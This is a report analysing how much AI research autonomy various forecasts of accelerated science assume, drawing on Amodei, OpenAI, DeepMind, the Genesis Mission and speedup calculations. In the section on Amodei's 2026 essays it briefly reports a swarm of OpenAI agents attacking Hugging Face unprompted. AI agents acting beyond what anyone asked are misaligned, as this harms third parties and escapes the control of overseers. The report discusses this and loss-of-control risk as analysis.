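# Autonomy assumptions in forecasts of AI-accelerated science

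## What autonomy means in research

Research autonomy is how much of a project an AI carries through without a person choosing the next step or approving the result. In AI-accelerated science, AI does part of the research so that results come sooner. Since the 1960s, programs have helped scientists with bounded problems, such as working out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum or, more recently, a protein's shape from its sequence. Some forecasts now predict far more. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Such forecasts raise the question of whether AI can do this while scientists run the research, or only if it runs the research itself.

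In one picture of the future, a scientist with a question gives an AI tool bounded tasks, reads the results and decides what to do with them. Some laboratories already work roughly this way. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), which also quotes Amodei's forecast, describes biologists at the two institutes using agents built on Anthropic's Claude model. The agents analyse and annotate data and help with coordination, work that can otherwise make a project take years.

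In the other picture, the researchers are AI systems. A datacenter runs a great many copies, and a few people set the goals, control the budget and check in occasionally. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats his definition of "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. It completes tasks that take hours, days or weeks as a good employee would, asking for clarification where necessary. It has no body, but it can order materials, direct experiments and operate laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies run at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the response time of the physical world may limit them. The definition doesn't specify how many people oversee the copies, but people could hardly approve each step with that many copies working at that speed.

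The datacenter differs from the tool in more than autonomy. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, says autonomy should be reported separately from capability (how well a system performs), generality (the range of fields it covers), scale (how many agents and experiments it coordinates) and reliability. Amodei's definition raises the first three together with autonomy. Crediting the speedup he predicts to autonomy therefore requires first asking what equally capable and equally numerous copies would achieve if scientists still had to approve their work. Scientists might keep that role, since King notes that people may closely supervise even a highly capable system for safety or legal reasons. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario for companies that falls between the two pictures, in which 100 people do the work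 of 10,000 or 100,000 and still decide the direction.

### The steps of a project

Most empirical projects pass through seven steps, often with a lot of backtracking. The table shows who or what decides at each step. Here, an AI "decides" when its output determines what happens next unless someone intervenes.

| Step | A scientist with an AI tool | A datacenter of AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The scientist | People set a broad goal; the AI picks the questions under it |
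| Forming hypotheses | The scientist, sometimes from a list the AI supplies on request | The AI proposes, ranks and drops hypotheses |
| Designing the study | The scientist settles controls, sample sizes and methods; the AI may draft | The AI designs the study and divides the budget among studies |
| Executing | The scientist decides what to run and when | The AI runs code and robots, and directs technicians where it needs hands |
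| Analysing | The scientist picks the analysis and interprets it; the AI computes | The AI picks the analysis, interprets it and selects the next experiment |
| Checking | The scientist and colleagues | Other AI copies; people inspect at agreed review points |
| Publishing | The scientist writes or edits the paper and signs it | The AI writes; people may keep the decision to release |

The table sorts decisions, not labour. An AI tool may do almost all the typing in a project that a scientist fully controls, and an AI is no less autonomous when a human technician pipettes on its instructions. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of chemistry systems built on large language models, puts a robot that replays a fixed human protocol at the lowest level of its autonomy scale, because nothing the robot measures changes what it does.

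Li and colleagues also give a usable test for when a person's involvement counts. They look for mandatory gates, meaning interventions without which the ordinary workflow cannot continue. Watching the system, holding an emergency stop and setting constraints at the outset are not gates. Required approval before an instrument runs is one. AutoLabs, a system that writes and corrects laboratory protocols, falls short of their rung for physical experiments for exactly this reason, since a person must verify each protocol before the hardware executes it. They propose a simple measure to go with the test:

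R = (mandatory human gates) / (consequential decisions in the workflow)

A project scores 0.9 if a scientist must approve 18 of its 20 consequential decisions, and 0.1 if people approve only the goal and the final paper. The ratio counts every approval equally, although some matter more than others. King would weight them by significance, since replacing a reagent bottle is a trivial intervention, while supplying the decisive idea is close to doing the science.

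This makes claims of autonomy hard to verify from the outside. Experts can repair a system's reasoning without any trace in the paper, so King wants the record of a project to show who selected the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, designed the experiment, resolved the failures, chose the analysis and formulated the claim. Without such records, even careful readers disagree. In *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a second person also labelled the autonomy of ten systems, and the two sets of labels matched for only half of them. The second reader saw only abstracts, so this probably overstates the disagreement, but it is still a reason to treat any single label as coarse.

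### Six levels of autonomy

King's scale runs from 0 to 5, based on what is left for people to do. He does not assign levels to particular systems, so this report places the examples below according to his descriptions of them. The exceptions are the enzyme search, which comes from Anthropic's *Agents in biology*, and the level 5 example, which is hypothetical.

| Level | What the system does | What people do | Example |
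|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Only the calculations, searches or transformations that someone explicitly requests | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions | A search for all human kinases (a family of enzymes) that contain a given domain |
| 1: task | One bounded task, such as analysing data or retrieving literature | Define the task, provide the inputs, interpret the result | AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence |
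| 2: workflow | Several linked tasks; may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and step in repeatedly to select, pass on information or approve | Robin, whose agents search the biology literature, propose experiments and interpret the data, without robots to run the experiments |
| 3: closed loop | Selects and runs experiments, analyses them and updates a model, all within a fixed question | Set the objective, the available actions and the boundaries | Eve, a robot that screens compounds for drug discovery and uses each round of results to pick the next |
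| 4: research programme | Formulates subsidiary questions, tests hypotheses, integrates and communicates results within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points | The AI Scientist comes nearest: it takes machine-learning research from idea to manuscript, in software only |
| 5: open-ended | Identifies important problems, invents concepts and methods, and carries out long programmes | Stay out of the discovery process | None yet; it might be a system that finds existing microscopes inadequate for a problem it chose, and designs a new instrument |

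Placing The AI Scientist at level 4 is generous. It covers the right steps, but King considers its insights largely incremental and tightly limited by the code it starts from. Its users also supply a topic and a template. According to King, current systems rarely decide for themselves which problems matter.

In what follows, levels 0 and 1 are human-directed tools, levels 2 and 3 are supervised agents, and levels 4 and 5 are autonomous AI researchers. A system is an agent rather than a tool if it chooses the next action. Ding and colleagues use the same criterion, defining a research agent as a system that itself selects the next action within at least one stage of research, which excludes a chatbot whose user directs every step. Scientist AI, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a system that explains and predicts but takes no actions, is a tool by this criterion, however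 intelligent it becomes. An agent becomes an autonomous researcher when it also sets the research programme's questions. Eve picks thousands of compounds but does not choose which disease to work on, so it is not an autonomous researcher.

Agents at levels 2 and 3 are both supervised, but a level 2 project stops many times to wait for a person, while a level 3 project need not stop until it has exhausted the question that people gave it. Level 3 may therefore already offer much of the speed that an autonomous researcher might gain, in fields where someone can set the question and the permitted experiments in advance.

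Other 2026 surveys define the levels differently. Ding and colleagues place The AI Scientist at level 4 on a scale that ends at 5 because its results feed into its next step, whereas *AutoResearch AI* (2026) places it at level 2 on a scale that ends at 4 because people must still verify its output. King's scale measures human intervention, not scientific merit, so a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work.

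### Two kinds of speedup

"Faster science" can mean that each project ends sooner or that more projects end each year. The duration speedup is the old length of a project divided by its new length. The throughput speedup is the new number of projects completed per year divided by the old number.

Suppose a laboratory runs one project at a time, and each project takes 24 months: 12 for cell culture and animal work, and 12 for reading, planning, analysis and writing. The laboratory work is non-compressible time, because applying more intelligence doesn't make cells and animals grow faster. If an AI tool halves the desk work, a project takes 18 months, a duration speedup of 24/18, or 1.33. Because the laboratory still runs one project at a time, its throughput speedup is also 1.33.

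Suppose instead that AI researchers take over the desk work, finish it in one month per project and run 20 projects side by side. Each project lasts 13 months, a duration speedup of about 1.8. The laboratory completes 20 projects every 13 months instead of one every 24, a throughput speedup of about 37. Most of that comes from running 20 projects at once, which requires 20 times the benches and animals. With that many benches and animals, 20 human teams would also have multiplied output by 20, but autonomy removes the need to find those teams.

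Duration speedup and throughput differ because different things limit them. Autonomy shortens a project by removing time spent waiting for a person to read a result, make a decision or return from a conference. It cannot shorten the project below its non-compressible part, so in this laboratory the duration speedup never exceeds 2, even with infinitely fast AI. Throughput depends on how much human attention each project needs. If a project needs six months of a scientist's attention, one scientist can handle two projects a year, however many copies of the AI are available. If it needs one week, the same scientist can handle about 50. Beyond that, laboratory space, materials or patients set the limit.

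Software development is an early example of the attention limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code, the people who review it became the constraint. The company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, the rule that when one part of a process speeds up, the remaining slow parts set the pace. Review is likely to become the limit sooner in software than in biology, because code is easy to test while biology experiments are slow.

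Removing the reviewers is an obvious response, and the harm it does depends on how much they contribute. King cites a preregistered meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. When the AI alone outperformed people, human involvement often lowered performance. Few research projects resemble the short tasks in these experiments, and an undetected laboratory error can waste months of work that cannot be sped up. King concludes that requiring approval of every machine action may slow science without making it more reliable, and that unrestricted autonomy is dangerous where people understand the machine's failures poorly. He also doubts that throughput is a good measure of value, since one deep explanation may contribute more than hundreds of narrow optimisations.

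Neither speedup translates directly into Amodei's forecast, which is about the progress of whole fields. When a discovery depends on a long chain of projects, each needing the result of the one before, only shorter projects make it happen sooner. When it depends on testing many independent candidates, as in a search for a drug, higher throughput can do so. The kind of autonomy needed for a tenfold compression of biology therefore depends on how much of the coming century's work has to happen in sequence.

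## How much autonomy AI developers' forecasts assume

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that many, perhaps most, of biology's major discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. His forecast is therefore mainly about throughput, and it requires far more researchers than biology has now. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the US government have also published forecasts or goals, which differ considerably in how much of the research they would hand over to AI.

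### What Amodei builds into "powerful AI"

Amodei's forecast begins when powerful AI arrives, so it assumes all six properties in his definition of that term. The AI is highly intelligent, can work unaided on long tasks, can control laboratory equipment, and runs as millions of fast copies that can work separately or as a team. It also has every interface that a person working remotely has, so it can give people instructions as well as take them.

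Only the long unaided tasks involve research autonomy in the strict sense, and the autonomy is fairly modest, since someone still assigns the task and the AI can ask questions. It could be level 2 or level 3 on King's scale, depending on how broad the task is.

Amodei goes further when he turns to biology. He describes AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs and runs experiments, invents methods, and tells people which experiments to do, as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students. This is his reply to the many biologists who doubt that AI will change their field much because it can analyse data better but cannot produce more data or improve their quality. He calls this narrower view of AI the most common misconception about his argument: "I am not talking about AI as merely a tool to analyze data." The virtual biologist is at level 4. King's level 5 also includes inventing methods,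 but Amodei's virtual biologist does not necessarily decide which diseases matter most.

Amodei assumes more autonomy than he needs to answer the biologists. His answer requires AI to improve experiments as well as analysis, but a tool could do some of that by designing better experiments for scientists to approve and run. He also has AI direct the whole research process rather than just improve it, which matters mostly for how many projects can run at once.

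He names five things that would still hold powerful AI back:

- The outside world has its own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too little accelerator data to choose among them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much further ahead, whatever the intelligence applied.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
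- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Amodei expects AI to work around several of these limits in time, for instance by developing laboratory-dish experiments that replace animal studies. He does not list scientists' attention as a limit, and has no reason to, since an AI that runs the work itself does not need a person to approve each step. For a human-directed tool, attention would be a sixth limit, and in a laboratory with ample equipment and data, it might constrain the work before the others did.

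### From one discovery a year to ten

Amodei estimates that biologists make roughly one major discovery a year, often a technique for measuring living things or intervening in them, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. His examples include genome sequencing, the gene-editing method CRISPR, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogramme a patient's immune cells to attack a target such as cancer. He argues that many more talented, creative researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. At ten times the current rate, five to ten years would produce as many major discoveries as 50 to 100 years would otherwise.

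He supports the tenfold figure by looking at what held earlier discoveries back. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that discovery depends on skill rather than random search. Successful projects are often small or begin as afterthoughts. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

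The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Researchers noticed the unusual repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but experiments didn't show that they belong to a bacterial immune system until 2007. Gene editing followed within about six years. Most of the 25 years were spent finding out what the sequences did, which took laboratory work and a growing stock of sequenced genomes. A more perceptive reader of the literature might have saved some of that time, but probably not most of it. The fact that some scientists make repeated discoveries is also ambiguous evidence, since a first success brings money, staff and good collaborators.

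The estimate also leaves out progress in biology that doesn't come from major discoveries. If major discoveries drive half of all progress and the other half continues at its old pace, a tenfold rise in discoveries would make the field progress 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1). Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, at the slow end of Amodei's range. He reaches ten times by also claiming that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries.

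The steps of this argument need different amounts of autonomy. Amodei does not use King's scale, so the levels below are interpretations of what each step requires.

| Step | What AI has to contribute | Lowest level that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| A few discoveries drive most progress | Nothing; this is a claim about the past | None |
| Smarter scientists would find connections that others miss | Good suggestions drawn from wide reading | 1 or 2 |
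| Many more researchers would pursue many projects at once | Projects that do not wait for a scientist | 3 where people can fix the questions in advance, otherwise 4 |
| Discoveries become treatments | Drugs with larger effects, and better models of disease | 1 or 2, if scientists can supply enough attention |

Amodei thinks hundreds of discoveries are waiting for scientists who are better at linking what biology already knows. A human-directed tool could plausibly supply those links. A biologist could ask a sufficiently capable tool which bacterial mechanisms might have other uses, then choose which suggestion to test. Amodei's proof of principle also comes from tools, AlphaFold and the protein-design system AlphaProteo, and he concedes that this is evidence from "a narrow tool in a narrow domain".

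Autonomy matters most for the number of projects researchers can pursue. Biology will make ten times as many discoveries only if researchers pursue far more promising projects, many of which will fail. If each project needs months of a scientist's attention, the number of scientists limits how many can be pursued. Some of the delays Amodei describes also came from scientific communities that did not support promising work, as with mRNA vaccines. An autonomous AI researcher could pursue ideas that scientists reject, if whoever controls its budget allowed it to, but a tool directed by those scientists would not help.

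Amodei's remarks about jobs suggest that research throughput could rise tenfold without full autonomy. He writes that as long as AI is better at only 90% of a job, the people doing the other 10% become highly leveraged. Similarly, a scientist who does a tenth of the work on each project could run ten projects in the time that one takes now. AI would have to do the other nine-tenths reliably enough that checking it did not use up the time saved, and laboratories would need ten times their present capacity. If AI did half the work, the gain would be only twofold.

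Amodei does not predict a hundredfold speedup. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical about 100 years in one, although both imply a rate at least 100 times today's. The difference is the delay before results arrive. Experiments and new equipment take a certain amount of time, and researchers have to repeat the cycle a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. Millions of AI copies could run many cycles in parallel, but each cycle would take just as long. This fixed delay matters little over a decade but could prevent most of the gain over one year.

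Speeding up clinical trials depends less on AI autonomy. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so they need many patients to detect a small benefit. A drug with a large effect can be tested and approved faster, and he notes that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. He thinks his forecast allows for a delay of about a year per drug, with many drugs tested in parallel and a few rounds of iteration. This requires better drugs, whether people or AI discover them. The approach works poorly for ageing, and he acknowledges that people might double the human lifespan within the decade without yet knowing it.

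He applies the same reasoning to neuroscience and mental illness. He also argues that research on how artificial neural networks learn and compute is likely to help people understand the brain, even if only humans do the neuroscience.

Amodei says all of these numbers are guesses, and suggests treating the essay as a starting point for a group of experts in biology, economics and other fields. Readers who expect AI to go well beyond the best human scientists may find the forecast slow, since AI would keep improving over the decade it covers. He answers that more intelligence brings diminishing returns once experiments and data become the limit. His forecast therefore depends on the five limits being loose enough to allow a tenfold speedup but tight enough to rule out a far larger one.

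### What Amodei's 2026 essays change

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei gives more weight to AI's role in its own development. He had written in a footnote to the 2024 essay that powerful AI would probably help build even more powerful AI, but with a smaller effect than people might imagine. In 2026 he wrote that this feedback loop was already speeding up Anthropic's work, and that the point at which one generation of AI autonomously builds the next might be only one to two years away.

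He also asks readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, this time from the viewpoint of a national security adviser. His list of worries begins with "autonomy risks", by which he means that the AI systems might have goals that conflict with people's. This is different from research autonomy, but the two are connected in practice because an AI system with unwanted goals can do more damage when nobody approves its steps.

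Amodei's 2026 argument involves autonomous AI research, which affects when powerful AI arrives, and autonomous biology research, which affects how fast biology advances afterwards. AI research takes place largely in software and on chips, without cells to grow, so developers could automate much of it before any system can run a biology programme. Progress in automating AI research is therefore weak evidence that the biological speedup will follow.

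In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036. His 2024 essay gave the same dates, putting the achievements on its list 7 to 12 years away on an aggressive timeline. However, the 2024 forecast included about two years for powerful AI to arrive, which the 2026 forecast leaves out.

In the same essay, Amodei called for developers to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had asked them to. Cooperation among many copies is one of the six properties that make powerful AI so productive in his forecast, but in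 this incident it made the failure more dangerous. Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time to align their models with human intentions. Such a delay would probably postpone the medical gains too.

Amodei followed this with a legislative outline in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their own successors. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*). He says that building a successor still takes human involvement, but that AI models may soon be able to do it alone.

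The waiting period covers work on future AI models, so it does not by itself stop a new model from doing biology. It may delay the start of the period Amodei forecasts without slowing what happens afterwards. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, responded by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such limits could affect biology as well as AI research.

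### OpenAI's intern and researcher

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman announced two milestones OpenAI had set itself for automating research. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes him as saying it was plausible OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. The company says it has reached the first.

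OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the research intern as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks while people direct it. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher several days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. That puts the intern at level 2. It is an agent, since it chooses many of its own actions within a task, but people decide what the results mean for the programme. People also intervene during the tasks, at least once in over half of the successful ones that would take a person four to eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the result as a layer of agents working in parallel around human researchers, each on a bounded piece of the work.

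The 2028 milestone is harder to place. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took it to mean an AI that handles entire research projects autonomously. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, envisions a research laboratory in a data centre, which sounds much like Amodei's "country of geniuses". Both descriptions suggest level 4.

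OpenAI's September 2026 wording is more cautious. The automated AI researcher it aims to build would advance deep learning and alignment while working "under human supervision". Supervision could mean approving every large experiment or reading a report once a month, and neither the word "automated" nor the date shows which. If people approved every large experiment, they would control most of the consequential decisions and the system might be at level 2 or 3. If they only read a monthly report, it could be at level 4.

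OpenAI attaches no speedup figure to either milestone. It says that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but that overall progress probably won't keep pace with measures such as the amount of code its researchers write or the number of experiments they run. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, as code review did at Anthropic. Computing power is another limit, because a thousand autonomous AI researchers would have to share the same chips, just as a thousand virtual biologists would have to share laboratory benches.

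Both milestones are about AI research. OpenAI expects the resulting models to improve human welfare, but it does not forecast how much faster medicine would move. It also says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that whether to proceed must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says that AI that can build itself could do enormous good for science and healthcare, but warns that people might lose control of it.

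### Forecasts that describe AI as a tool

Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that built AlphaFold, usually describes AI as something scientists use. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has called AI the ultimate tool for science. The AI co-scientist, which Google introduced in 2025, fits this description and belongs at level 2. A scientist states a research goal, and a group of agents generates, criticises and ranks hypotheses for the scientist to consider. Google presented it as a collaborator for scientists rather than a replacement.

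Hassabis's forecasts are nevertheless similar in scale to Amodei's. He said in 2025 that AI might help to cure all disease, perhaps within about a decade. He also said that existing systems could not come up with a truly new question or conjecture, but that he expected some to do so within five to ten years. An AI that finds important problems for itself would be approaching level 5. Hassabis's description of AI as a tool therefore reflects who he wants to be in charge, but it doesn't show that his forecast would hold if AI stayed at level 1 or 2. He has not published a step-by-step argument like Amodei's, so it is hard to tell which forms of AI the disease forecast depends on.

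The US government's Genesis Mission aims for a far smaller speedup. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), which compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy, which leads the effort, aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025). In June 2026, Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, repeated that goal and applied it to the whole trillion-dollar-a-year American research effort, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026).

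The difference from Amodei's forecast is larger than "double" and "tenfold" suggest. If productivity doubled steadily over ten years, it would grow by about 7% a year. With the same people and money, the decade would produce about 14 years of research at the old rate, while Amodei expects 50 to 100. The comparison is rough because there is no agreed measure of scientific productivity, let alone of impact.

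The Genesis Mission starts from a concern about research labour that Amodei partly shares. In its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the White House complains that it now takes more researchers to achieve the same output. Amodei would add AI researchers, while the mission mostly aims to get more from the existing system. According to the White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), AI will automate experiment design, speed up simulations and generate predictive models. Axios' *Trump orders wide-ranging "Genesis Mission" to boost AI research* (2025) describes the planned platform as one for scientists and engineers to use in their work, with a portfolio of energy and national-security challenges for participants to pursue.

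That would put most of the mission at levels 1 and 2. The plans also allow for more autonomy, since Converge Digest reports that the platform is meant to deploy autonomous AI agents across the priority fields. Doubling productivity may not require such agents, because if AI did half of scientists' work under their direction, each scientist could in principle run twice as many projects, as long as equipment and funding kept up.

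### The forecasts side by side

Amodei's tenfold speedup assumes autonomous AI researchers, while the Genesis Mission's doubling relies mostly on tools. This is consistent with autonomy accounting for much of the difference but doesn't prove it, because Amodei also assumes far more capable AI and far more copies of it. Hassabis doesn't fit the pattern well, because he forecasts a speedup about as large as Amodei's but describes AI as a tool. Proponents of slow-diffusion views, who expect institutions to take decades to adopt new technology, dispute all of these timetables for reasons beyond autonomy.

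| Forecast or goal | Claimed speedup | Period | Autonomy level | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine in 5 to 10, about tenfold | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | 4 | Speed of experiments, missing data, complexity, human constraints, physical laws |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Cures for most major diseases; no multiple given | 2031 to 2036 | 4, if the 2024 argument still applies | Safety work must keep up, so developers should slow down |
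| OpenAI, research intern | None given | Reached in September 2026, by its own measurements | 2 | Human steering, tasks that resist automation, computing power |
| OpenAI, automated AI researcher | None given | March 2028 | 2 to 4, depending on what supervision means | Human control, safety, computing power |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Possible cures for all disease; no multiple given | About a decade from 2025 | 2 for the AI co-scientist; unclear for the forecast | In 2025, AI could not yet pose truly new questions |
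| Department of Energy, Genesis Mission | Twofold productivity and impact | A decade from November 2025 | Mostly 1 and 2, with some autonomous agents planned | Needs a new generation of AI supercomputers |

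## The speedup of one research project with and without autonomy

Forecasts about whole fields are hard to check, but the length of a single project can be calculated from estimates of how much faster AI does each part. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) did this for biomedical research in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* The Vienna-based team released the study as a preprint in August 2025, and *Scientific Reports* published the peer-reviewed version under the same title in January 2026.

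### The formula and a 36-month example

They divide a project into nine tasks: knowledge synthesis (reading and combining the literature), idea and hypothesis generation, experiment design, ethics approval and permits, experiment execution, data analysis, results interpretation, manuscript preparation and publication. They count experiment execution as the only physical task and the other eight as cognitive, including the months a paper spends in peer review.

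They compare two levels of AI with research as people do it now. "Next-level" AI automates part of the work but needs a lot of human intervention, as several existing systems do. "Maximum-level" AI does expert-level research with little or no human supervision. Next-level AI corresponds roughly to levels 1 and 2 on King's scale. Maximum-level AI corresponds to level 4, because people still give it high-level guidance.

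Their formula separates the time that AI can shorten from the time that it can't:

total research time = (compressible time / speedup factor) + non-compressible time

They apply it to a hypothetical project of 36 months, about the length of a PhD. It has 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are non-compressible, because cells have to grow or a tumour has to develop, so AI can shorten the other nine. They assume that next-level AI does everything compressible twice as fast, while maximum-level AI does cognitive work 100 times as fast and laboratory work 25 times as fast:

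- Next level: 24/2 + 9/2 + 3 = 12 + 4.5 + 3 = 19.5 months, a duration speedup of 36/19.5, or 1.8
- Maximum level: 24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 0.24 + 0.36 + 3 = 3.6 months, a duration speedup of 36/3.6, or 10

The table gives all nine combinations.

| | Laboratory work without AI | Laboratory work 2x faster | Laboratory work 25x faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work without AI | 36.0 months (1x) | 31.5 months (1.1x) | 27.4 months (1.3x) |
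| Cognitive work 2x faster | 24.0 months (1.5x) | 19.5 months (1.8x) | 15.4 months (2.3x) |
| Cognitive work 100x faster | 12.2 months (3x) | 7.7 months (4.7x) | 3.6 months (10x) |

Fast robots alone barely help in this example, since most of the project is reading, planning, analysis and writing. The three non-compressible months make up 8% of the original project but 83% of the fastest one, and they would limit the speedup to 12 even if AI took no time. *Potential and limitations of AI in biomedical research* (2026), MedUni Vienna's announcement of the study, describes the result as a tenfold acceleration of progress. The formula covers only the duration of one project, so it does not show how fast a field would move.

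The difference between 1.8x and 10x combines the effects of autonomy and capability, because maximum-level AI is also far more capable than next-level AI. The example also leaves out the human approvals that remain. According to the preprint, people at the maximum level still sign off the ethics application, approve the publication and may check the hypothesis before the AI pursues it. At 100x, the 24 months of cognitive work shrink to about a week, which would have to include every wait for approval. If those waits added a month to the project, the speedup would fall from 10x to 7.8x.

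### Where the speedup factors come from

The 2x, 25x and 100x come from a review of studies published up to March 2025. Hebenstreit and colleagues found 20 speedup factors in 16 publications, eight for cognitive tasks and 12 for physical ones. Most were either low (below 3x) or high (above 10x for physical tasks and above 50x for cognitive tasks). They based the next level on the low group and the maximum level on the high group.

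The 100x speedup for cognitive work is based on three systems. PaperQA2 wrote Wikipedia-style scientific articles in eight minutes each, compared with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors report. The human figure comes from a 2008 article about people who write Wikipedia's featured articles, so nobody timed people and the AI on the same assignment. Another system analysed gene-activity data in five minutes, compared with 10 to 12 hours at two university facilities. BioResearcher finished a cycle of purely computational research in about eight hours, compared with the usual 7 to 14 weeks. The reported speedup of 150 to 300 times includes nights and weekends in those weeks. With 40-hour weeks, it would be 35 to 70 times.

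There is more evidence for physical tasks, but it is also mixed. Of the eight speedup factors above 10x, two are projections, one is a commercial laboratory's claim about its own service, and one is a PhD student's account of repeating years of work in a week. A robotic chemist did 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as by hand, partly because it handled 16 samples at once. This is mainly a throughput gain, which shortens a project only if the project needs many experiments that can run in parallel.

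Speedups for a single task or under ideal conditions can be much larger than speedups for whole projects in practice. The commercial laboratory says it produces publishable data 90 times as fast, but that its customers publish only twice as fast. A self-driving laboratory that engineers proteins could at best finish a project 15 to 50 times as fast as people, if it ran continuously. Its actual project took six months, including shipping delays, and people would have needed 6 to 12 months. Hebenstreit and colleagues treat the reported factors as upper limits and warn that publications may favour optimistic results. Even the 2x for current systems has a weak basis, because three of the five low cognitive factors come from consulting, professional writing and coding.

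*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed laboratories where machine learning picks the experiments and robots run them. It found a median speedup of 6, well below 25, but the two figures measure different things. The review compares the AI's way of picking experiments with a reference strategy, not with a person at a bench. Putting 6 into the formula gives 0.24 + 1.5 + 3 = 4.7 months, a speedup of 7.6. If the factor of 25 is kept but cognitive work goes only 10 times as fast instead of 100, the project takes 5.8 months, a speedup of 6.3. The formula therefore still gives a large speedup if the factors are several times too high, as long as nothing in the project has to wait for a person.

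### If people keep part of the thinking

The effect of autonomy can be separated from that of capability by giving the project the most capable AI and letting people keep some of the cognitive work. The calculation below is an extension and does not appear in the study. Let h be the fraction of the 24 cognitive months that people still spend at the old pace. The AI does the rest of the cognitive work at 100x, and the laboratory part stays at 9/25 + 3 = 3.36 months:

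total time = 24h + 24(1 − h)/100 + 3.36

If people keep 10%, they spend 2.4 months, the AI spends 21.6/100 = 0.22 months, and the project takes 2.4 + 0.22 + 3.36 = 5.98 months. Dividing 36 by 5.98 gives a speedup of 6.0.

| Share that people keep (h) | People's months | AI's cognitive months | Laboratory months | Total | Duration speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.24 | 3.36 | 3.6 | 10x |
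| 1% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 3.36 | 3.8 | 9.4x |
| 10% | 2.4 | 0.22 | 3.36 | 6.0 | 6.0x |
| 25% | 6 | 0.18 | 3.36 | 9.5 | 3.8x |
| 50% | 12 | 0.12 | 3.36 | 15.5 | 2.3x |

A small human share makes the project much longer in relative terms because everything else has become so fast. If people keep 10% of the thinking, that adds only 2.4 months, but the project is then two-thirds longer than with full autonomy. The AI's speed hardly matters at this point. Even if the AI took no time, a project in which people kept 25% of the thinking would still take nine months.

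Much of the gap between 1.8x and 10x still comes from capability. The project takes 19.5 months with next-level AI and 9.5 months with the most capable AI when people keep a quarter of the thinking, so better AI saves ten months without removing anybody. Removing the people saves another six. An institution that wants results sooner might reasonably accept those six months to keep human judgement, but a forecast of a tenfold speedup has to assume that the people are removed.

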